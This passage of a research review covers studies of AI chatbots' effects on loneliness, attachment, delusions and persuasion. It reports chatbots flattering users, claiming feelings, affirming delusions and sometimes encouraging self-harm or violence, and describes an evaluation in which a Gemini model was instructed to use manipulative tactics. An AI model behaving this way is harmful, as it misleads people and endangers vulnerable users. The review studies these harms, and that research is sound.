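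The trial also tested whether vulnerable people are more affected. It compared 31 Replika users who scored worse on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures with 47 who scored better, and found no significant difference in how much the chatbot had affected their social lives. People who saw the chatbot as more human did report larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones, and people who wanted company at the start saw it as more human. Lonelier people did not, so loneliness and wanting company may be different risks.

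The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 77 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, several times the size of those found in larger studies. The comparison of 31 people with 47 could have missed even bigger differences.

Other trials have had conflicting results on whether chatbots relieve loneliness. 404 Media reports one in which new college students texted either a chatbot or a randomly chosen stranger, and only texting the stranger significantly reduced loneliness. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by De Freitas and others in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with a person did. Both results could be right if chatbots mostly provide short-term relief, as in the UK experiment, where the warm models lifted people's mood for a while but didn't improve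 their health over the month.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study the effects of chatbots by asking people to stop using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the common services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

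Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that took the longer break. This would move an average person from 50th to about 46th among 100 people ranked from least to most lonely. The longer break also led people to report more social support and more frequent in-person contact, but it made no significant difference to their mood, general well-being or working hours.

Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared dealt with relationships or personal reflection, so these were not mainly people looking for a companion. If AI made them lonelier, it was probably because they asked it questions they would otherwise have asked someone they knew. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas during the break.

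This mechanism fits the design view less well than the view that relying on AI weakens abilities, because a cold but useful assistant would have the same effect. People who had held their accounts longer also benefited more from the break, though the benefit did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. Long-standing users may have lost more of the habit of asking people, or they may differ from newer users in other ways.

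There are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and perhaps whether there is one:

- Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Someone who has given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable.
- Those who completed the longer break earned a bonus of 80 dollars, while the others earned less than 6 dollars for their one day.
- 86% of the longer-break group answered the last survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the other group. Of those who answered, 19% of the longer-break group had broken the rules, which would tend to make the effect look smaller.
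- The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more. They found one a third of that size, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the break did nothing.

Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the group that had taken the longer, two-week break was still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. The longer-break group said they were still using AI less, yet the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The break may have changed either how people sought help or how they described themselves.

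### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

A person who depends on a chatbot is also vulnerable to decisions by the company that runs it, which can change the character of thousands of people's companions in one afternoon.

About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, and paying subscribers could role-play sex with it. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's owner to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them first. Chatbots that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company offered the old version back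 to people who had joined before February.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023, before and after the company removed erotic roleplay from the app. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts hardly changed over the same weeks in 2022, and it did not rise after a different Replika update later in 2023. The removal very likely caused the reaction, since the company chose the date and the same community was posting before and after.

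Evidence about mental health is more limited. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about it rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. If those percentages refer to the same collection of posts, there were about four before the change and 63 after it. An increase from such a low starting point is hard to measure precisely, and people in distress may have been more likely to post than people who were less affected.

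Replika users also expected to grieve if they lost it. In a survey, 120 users rated their agreement that they would mourn its loss at an average of 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The respondents came from Replika's official forums, where devoted users gather.

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some people became attached to it too. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. One student told the company's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

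*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o during those days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work, including 6% that did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate. The complaints about work also matter, because losing a model can badly hurt someone who has built a business around how it behaves, even if they feel no affection for it.

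OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026). Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it understates the model's appeal, because most users lacked the subscription needed to choose it. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and some users tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

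The way a company withdraws a model may matter as well as the loss. In Lai's sample, posts complaining that OpenAI had taken away people's choice were also more likely to mention users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis of about 57,000 posts from the same movement, found users discussing notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether replacements were ready. A longer notice period would have given people time to save their conversations and finish their work, but neither analysis can show that it would have spared anyone grief.

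These episodes show that some users were attached to their chatbots, but not whether the chatbots caused the attachment. Sceptics also point out that distress at losing a chatbot doesn't establish addiction. But the source of the attachment makes little difference to how vulnerable the user is. A widower who turned to Replika because he was lonely and a contented student who came to need it through using it were both exposed to the same decision. The widower would probably find it harder to recover, especially if he had stopped seeing friends in the meantime.

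Attachment also makes a harmful design harder to correct. OpenAI made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, and The Decoder describes the model as known for pleasing people. A company that makes such a model less flattering may protect its users from bad advice but hurt those who loved its manner. If it keeps the old version to spare them, more people may become attached.

### How large are the effects, and for whom?

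Both explanations seem partly right. The year-long survey by Folk and Dunn gives reasonable evidence that people who feel disconnected turn to chatbots more. The UK experiment gives stronger evidence that a warm design makes ordinary adults somewhat more attached than a cold one. But the difference was six points out of 100 on a question about sadness, which is much milder than being unable to cope, and no trial described here has shown that a companion chatbot makes its average user lonelier. The best evidence that AI increases loneliness comes from people who mostly used it for practical tasks, and that effect was small.

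But a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a warm chatbot made one user in 200 severely dependent and lowered that person's well-being by one standard deviation. Of the roughly 800 people who used a relationship-seeking model in the UK experiment, four would be harmed this way, and the group's average well-being would fall by 0.005 standard deviations. The experiment could not distinguish effects smaller than about 0.05 standard deviations from zero. The trials also asked people to use a chatbot for only five or ten minutes a day, and it would be unethical to make people spend five hours a day with a companion.

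Conversations with companion chatbots suggest that signs of strong reliance are common and visible harm is less so. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. It found behaviour such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the chatbot's judgment in 63.2% of the histories, and visible harm to the person or their relationships in 10.5% (12 histories). Some harm would never appear in a chat, and the people who donated their chats may not be typical.

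It is unclear who is most at risk. The Replika trial found no sign that vulnerable people were more affected, but it included only 31 of them. The deactivation experiment suggests that long-standing users are more at risk, and the UK experiment suggests the same of people who discuss their feelings with a warm model. Neither group is on the usual lists of people who need protection, though lonely people may be more likely to belong to both.

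A better trial would recruit people who were about to start using a companion chatbot, measure their loneliness, and randomly assign them to a warm version, a cooler version or a waiting list. The two chatbot groups would use it as much as they liked for six months, then lose access for two weeks. If the design creates dependence, people with the warm version should use it more and miss it more, even if they weren't lonely at the start. If dependence comes from loneliness people already had, loneliness at the start should predict distress during the break about equally well in both chatbot groups, and the version should make little difference. If chatbots weaken people's ties to each other, both chatbot groups should see less of their friends than the waiting-list group does. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness would take about 1,600 people in each group at the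 end, unless repeated measurements made the results more precise.

Companies could study withdrawal with little extra harm to users. A company that has already decided to retire a model could choose at random which users lose it first and how much notice each gets, and survey them all before and after. Comparing those who had lost it with those who still had it would show how much distress the loss caused, how long it lasted and whether more notice helped.

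## Do chatbots make delusions and crises worse?

Someone who relies on a chatbot for company may also ask it whether a suspicion or a discovery makes sense. If the chatbot agrees too readily, it could strengthen a delusion, a belief held firmly despite evidence against it. Delusions are common in psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, and can also occur in mania, a state of extreme energy and confidence with little need for sleep. Journalists often call cases that involve chatbots "AI psychosis", which is not an established diagnosis.

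People who want protection for certain groups expect chatbots to worsen crises mainly in people who were already ill. If the chatbot's design creates the danger, the risk should depend on which model someone uses, and some people with no history of mental illness should fall ill too. Those who think relying on AI weakens people's abilities would expect users to get worse at testing their own beliefs. Sceptics expect that most people who have a crisis while using a chatbot would have had one anyway.

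### How a belief could harden

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person and a chatbot can strengthen each other's false beliefs in a loop. Suppose a man half-suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him, because two of them stopped talking when he walked in. He mentions it to a chatbot, which replies that his instincts are probably right. He takes this as confirmation from a well-informed outsider, grows more certain, and asks what they might be planning, which assumes that there is a plot. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its next reply is likely to assume a plot too. A friend might have pointed out that people stop talking for all sorts of reasons, but he may be seeing less of his friends.

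The name comes from *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce a delusion. Dohnány and colleagues think the loop could affect many people but is more dangerous for those with a mental illness. For example, people with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it won't reject them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic condition a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without psychosis, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the loop can occur without the chatbot believing anything.

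Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia in the user's messages led to more paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa. But no human took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot how to behave, which in some runs meant reinforcing paranoia.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) also found that people and chatbots influenced each other in dialogue, but the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If that is right, making a chatbot less likely to agree may not be enough once a conversation has gone wrong, because it will tend to stay consistent with what it has already written. The man might do better to start a new conversation, provided the chatbot has no memory of the old one.

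### Case reports and lawsuits

Individual cases are the weakest evidence, because nobody can tell what would have happened without the chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother. It is probably the first such case published in a peer-reviewed journal, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. She recovered with treatment but later relapsed, this time also believing ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She told her doctors she had long been prone to "magical thinking".

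Other cases have more than one possible cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies suggested she had supernatural powers. When her parents took her to hospital, she had delusions and was hearing voices, but she also had a mild fever and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of physical illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

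Clinicians' impressions differ too. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who reported seeing seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (Boles, 2026) reports that John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but that it never came.

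In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards. Lawsuits may eventually produce good evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over complete conversations. Until then, the lawsuits contain one side's account and the messages its lawyers selected.

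The largest collection of personal accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the group's website. About half came from the affected people and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had affirmed the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. Four of the 185 reports described a suicide.

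People filled in the form because they wanted to report harm, so these figures can't show how common it is. The clinicians also agreed only moderately about which reports described delusions. Among the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 had a psychiatric diagnosis but only eight had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. This partly supports the view that certain groups are at risk, but a safeguard limited to people with known psychosis would have missed most of the 95.

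In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its overly agreeable version of GPT-4o and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. The timing is weak evidence that either change caused the harm, because the survey opened in August 2025 and people are more likely to report something recent.

### What delusional users and chatbots wrote

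Chat logs are better evidence than recollections because they show what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some participants came through the Human Line Project, so they may also appear in Morrin's survey. The researchers defined 28 features of messages, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a language model to detect them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' majority judgment 77.9% of the time.

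More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

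Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express affection, and researchers can't tell these explanations apart using the logs.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. When users wrote about violence towards others (82 messages), the chatbots discouraged it in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violence: a third of cases in two places and 17% in another. Even 17% is alarming, because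 one bad reply could contribute to a death.

These logs show that chatbots took part in the delusions, but not that they caused them. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. About 81% of the chats used GPT-4o, which may have flattered healthy users almost as often as it flattered these users. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), Moore suggested only that the chatbots appear to contribute to people's delusions and perhaps encourage them.

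### Health records

Health records include patients who never contacted a journalist, a lawyer or a support group. The first large study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. These terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to learn about their illness or feel less lonely.

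*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt, covering 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The search found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI.

| How AI appeared in the notes | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
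|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use seemed to worsen the psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI featured in a delusion, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Ordinary use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Of the 28 patients in the first row, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 24 had received outpatient treatment, so the high share of first episodes doesn't show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Doctors may also ask more about recent events when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time than when someone with long-standing schizophrenia relapses, which would inflate the share of first episodes.

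Both studies probably missed many cases, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. The 28 Vanderbilt patients were 0.013% of those receiving mental health care. If the true number were ten times as high, that would still be only about one patient in 770. Neither study can show what would have happened to the patients without a chatbot.

### Has psychosis become more common?

No study has yet shown that chatbots have increased the rate of new cases of psychosis. The Danish study found that notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase is due to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the records show only a small part of the problem.

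Researchers can't simply compare the incidence of psychotic disorders before and after ChatGPT, because it was already changing. In Ontario, new diagnoses rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023, according to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026). ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nearly all of that rise came before it.

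A modest effect would also be hard to detect. Studies from many countries suggest about 27 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year. The Danish region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so it should have about 380 new cases a year. A 5% increase from chatbots would add 19, which is about as much as the yearly total varies by chance. In a country of 60 million, the same increase would add about 800 cases, which should be noticeable if doctors did not change how they diagnosed psychosis.

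OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates as roughly 560,000 people. But even if chatbots had no effect, a population of 800 million would have more than 200,000 new cases of psychosis each year, as well as many people who had been ill for years. ChatGPT's popularity alone would therefore lead one to expect roughly hundreds of thousands of ill users, which supports the sceptics' point about coincidence.

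### Simulated patients

Researchers can use simulated users to test how chatbots respond to vulnerable people without endangering anyone. The most thorough such test is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance. Each also had one of six aims: to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, help with a risky action, offer quick reassurance, become something they could depend on, agree that a problem was minor, or admire an extreme state of mind.

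This made 30 kinds of user. Each kind talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, played the users. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, with a message and a reply in each turn. Other language models then rated the chatbot's replies for 13 kinds of risk on a scale from 1 to 10.

Overall, the chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Their responses also depended on what the user wanted. They mostly responded safely to users with OCD, but less so when those users sought dependence or help with a risky action. They enabled self-harm more often when users with depression wanted them to glorify their suffering.

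Scores were significantly lower when the simulated user was a healthy adult with the same six aims. This may be partly because a reply that is harmless to one person can harm another. "Trust your instincts" is reasonable advice for someone choosing a flat but dangerous for someone who thinks the neighbours are poisoning him. This result fits the view that certain groups are at risk, while the large differences between chatbots fit the view that chatbot design matters.

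Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least concerning behaviour, with an average score of 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 showed the most. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations*, in Psychiatric News, describes a separate test in which replies to psychotic messages were also less appropriate than replies to ordinary ones. The gap was much smaller with GPT-5 than with the free version of ChatGPT.

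Claude Sonnet 4.5's score may be too favorable, because the model also played the users and a related model from Anthropic did the rating. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 in both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9. This was still lower than any other model's score in the main test, but they did not repeat the test for the other models. They also found that models rated their own replies more leniently than other models rated them.

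Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with users who had psychosis or mania. Some conversations stayed safe, some deteriorated gradually, some went wrong early and stayed bad, and some recovered. The researchers took roughly 500 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. This made later replies about 0.4 points less concerning over the next five turns. The result supports the finding that a chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones, and suggests that companies should try to catch a bad reply early.

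SIM-VAIL can't show how often chatbots fail with real patients, because the researchers told the simulated users to provoke failures. Some of the escalation may come from the simulated users pushing harder. The researchers also tested the models without the extra safeguards, memory and instructions that companies may add to their apps, and all nine models are now old. Most importantly, a simulated user can't become ill, so the test measures what chatbots write, not how it affects people.

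The ratings are uncertain too. Twenty-seven doctors judged how harmful 375 of the replies were, and their ratings correlated only modestly with one another (r = 0.41) and with the automated ratings (r = 0.49), where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that the automated rater is at least as reliable as an independent clinician, but a correlation of 0.41 makes that an easy standard to meet. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, agreed more closely with the automated ratings when he judged whole conversations. Averages over hundreds of conversations are therefore more trustworthy than the score for any one reply.

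Ten turns is also short compared with months of use. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through 30 simulated days with a user developing psychosis. It found four patterns of response, each of which could cause harm in a different way.

### Real conversations with companions

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to real people who are distressed or seeking help. It analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. It sorted users' messages into five types, such as showing distress or expressing an important belief, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as giving advice, asking follow-up questions or agreeing. It then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that best explain observed behaviour, to estimate how each chatbot tends to respond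 to each type of message.

GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions and offered warmth, and Character.AI had no dominant style, probably because its users create many different characters. When users expressed an important belief, the three did not differ clearly in how often they simply agreed.

Only the GPT-4.1 data cover the same people over time. The 110 participants talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks, and it gradually asked fewer follow-up questions when they were distressed. When the distress came from within rather than from outside events, the chatbot increasingly set limits or referred them to outside help instead of challenging what they wrote. Chu and colleagues worry that the replies most likely to make someone reconsider become rarer over time. But this chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so it may have needed to ask less, and referring someone to outside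 help may also be the right response.

In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people who scored higher for depression, anxiety and loneliness. If this finding holds up, it would be worrying, because these people may most need someone to question their conclusions. The audit did not measure whether anyone's mental health got worse, and its automated labelling missed about two-thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a limit or referred the user elsewhere.

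### Which came first, the illness or the chatbot?

People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, withdraw from friends and grow preoccupied with an idea for weeks or months before they see a doctor. A chatbot is available all night and will discuss the idea for as long as they like. Heavy chatbot use could therefore be an early sign of the illness instead of its cause. This would explain why so many of the Vanderbilt patients were in a first episode, and why the chat logs contain so much delusional talk. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed people only once about their psychosis risk and AI use, so it can't show which came first.

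Someone's illness may lead them to a chatbot that then makes it worse. This seems the most likely explanation for many of the cases, because the Vanderbilt researchers classed 18 of 28 as amplification and chatbots demonstrably affirm delusions. A delusion that would have faded, or that a friend would have noticed, might instead last long enough for the person to lose their job. There is much less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

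Chat logs would be more informative if researchers also knew how the person's symptoms changed. They could ask people at high risk of psychosis to share their conversations and rate each week how strongly they hold their unusual beliefs. If chatbots strengthen delusions by affirming them, conviction should rise more after weeks when the chatbot affirmed a belief than after weeks when it questioned one, even when the person started each week equally convinced. If the conversations only reflect the person's illness, the chatbot's replies should make little difference. UCSF and Stanford have begun studying patients' chat logs.

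Companies could also test a safer model by releasing it to some randomly chosen users a month before the rest, but psychosis is so rare that this would reveal only a large effect. With 10 million users in each group, about 225 people per group would develop psychosis that month, so the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 25% or more. Researchers would also need permission to link accounts to medical records.

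A trial in clinics for people at high risk of psychosis would need far fewer participants. Assigning anyone a chatbot that affirms delusions would be unethical, but researchers could give half the patients one designed to question delusions gently and suggest human help, while the others kept using whatever they normally used. If 15% of patients who kept their usual habits became psychotic within a year and the safer chatbot reduced that to 10%, the trial would need about 680 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. To find out whether chatbots also endanger people who aren't at high risk, researchers would have to ask every new patient with psychosis, and healthy people of similar age and background, about recent chatbot use.

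## Can AI manipulate people more effectively than people can?

Chatbots usually strengthen delusions without anyone intending it, but people can also set them up to change minds on purpose, whether to win votes, raise money or steal. Sceptics expect these chatbots to be little more persuasive than people. On the design view, their success should depend more on how the developer trains and instructs them than on who the user is. Those who think certain groups are especially vulnerable expect the chatbots to work mainly on those groups. Those who fear that reliance weakens judgment expect people to become easier to sway the longer they use AI.

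### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, and deception is manipulation that deliberately gives someone a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with "rational persuasion", which offers facts and sound reasons that the person is free to weigh.

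Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends a savings account. If it truthfully says that the account pays 4% and a rival's pays 3%, that is rational persuasion. If it says this when the rival's account pays 5%, it is deceiving the customer. If it suggests that a good father would have opened the account already, it is manipulating him through guilt, even if its claims about the account are true. On this view, the appeal to guilt wrongs him even if he ignores it, because it is an attempt to bypass his judgment. If he opens the account and loses money, he suffers a second harm.

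Most experiments measure only whether people change their minds, and a fair argument can change minds just as a trick can. Evidence that AI is persuasive therefore doesn't show that it is good at manipulation.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Early comparisons found AI about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined a small number of studies and found an overall difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Results varied with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

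Newer models have done better against stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

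| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

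The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, which fits the design view better than the view that only certain groups are at risk. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about an issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4 points).

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI by about 21 pence. But the fundraisers were typing to strangers, while canvassers normally talk to people. Experienced salespeople or trusted friends might also do better than anyone in these experiments.

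*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing deception. Quiz takers earned money for right answers while a persuader argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and to 55.1% with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop was about twice as large with the model. Another model, DeepSeek v3, also misled people more often than humans did, but it was no more persuasive than humans overall.

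People became harder to persuade over the course of a ten-question quiz. Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher than compliance with human persuaders, then fell by about one point with each further question, mostly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. This is evidence against the idea that exposure makes people easier to sway, although such a short quiz is a poor guide to the effects of years of use.

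### Personal data or sheer quantity of information?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the common fear that AI will persuade people by using what it knows about them. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, giving a model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale.

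Facts and evidence made much more difference. Models told to provide them shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Training also made models more persuasive. A small open model was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one when a second model helped it by predicting which reply would be most persuasive.

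The contest with the debaters tested the effect of quantity more directly. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Slower, shorter replies may have changed the conversation in other ways, but the ratings that changed most were for how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned.

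Models that made more claims also made more false ones. Claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when it was told to provide information. False claims didn't seem to be more persuasive than true ones, since telling a model to invent facts gave it no advantage. But people were poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up.

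Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why making more claims is more persuasive. If 37 claims are more likely than 12 to include the argument that matters to a particular person, the AI may be persuading that person rationally. If people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, the AI is exploiting a weakness in how they reason. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

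### A test of manipulation itself

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The topics were a public policy, a choice between two investment funds and a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictional, though participants didn't know this.

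About a third of the participants read static information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which also argued for one side. The model had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants. With the other half, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

The researchers counted how many people moved further towards the favoured side, having started out neutral or already leaning that way, and how many opponents changed sides. They also gave people the chance to sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and to spend part of their bonus on a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

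| Topic | Changes in belief, compared with the cards | Changes in behaviour, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the chatbot strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More people agreed to sign a petition, but donations did not clearly differ |
| Finance | Both versions strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More people invested their bonus, but requests for advice did not clearly differ |
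| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more beliefs, while the other version strengthened fewer | No clear difference |

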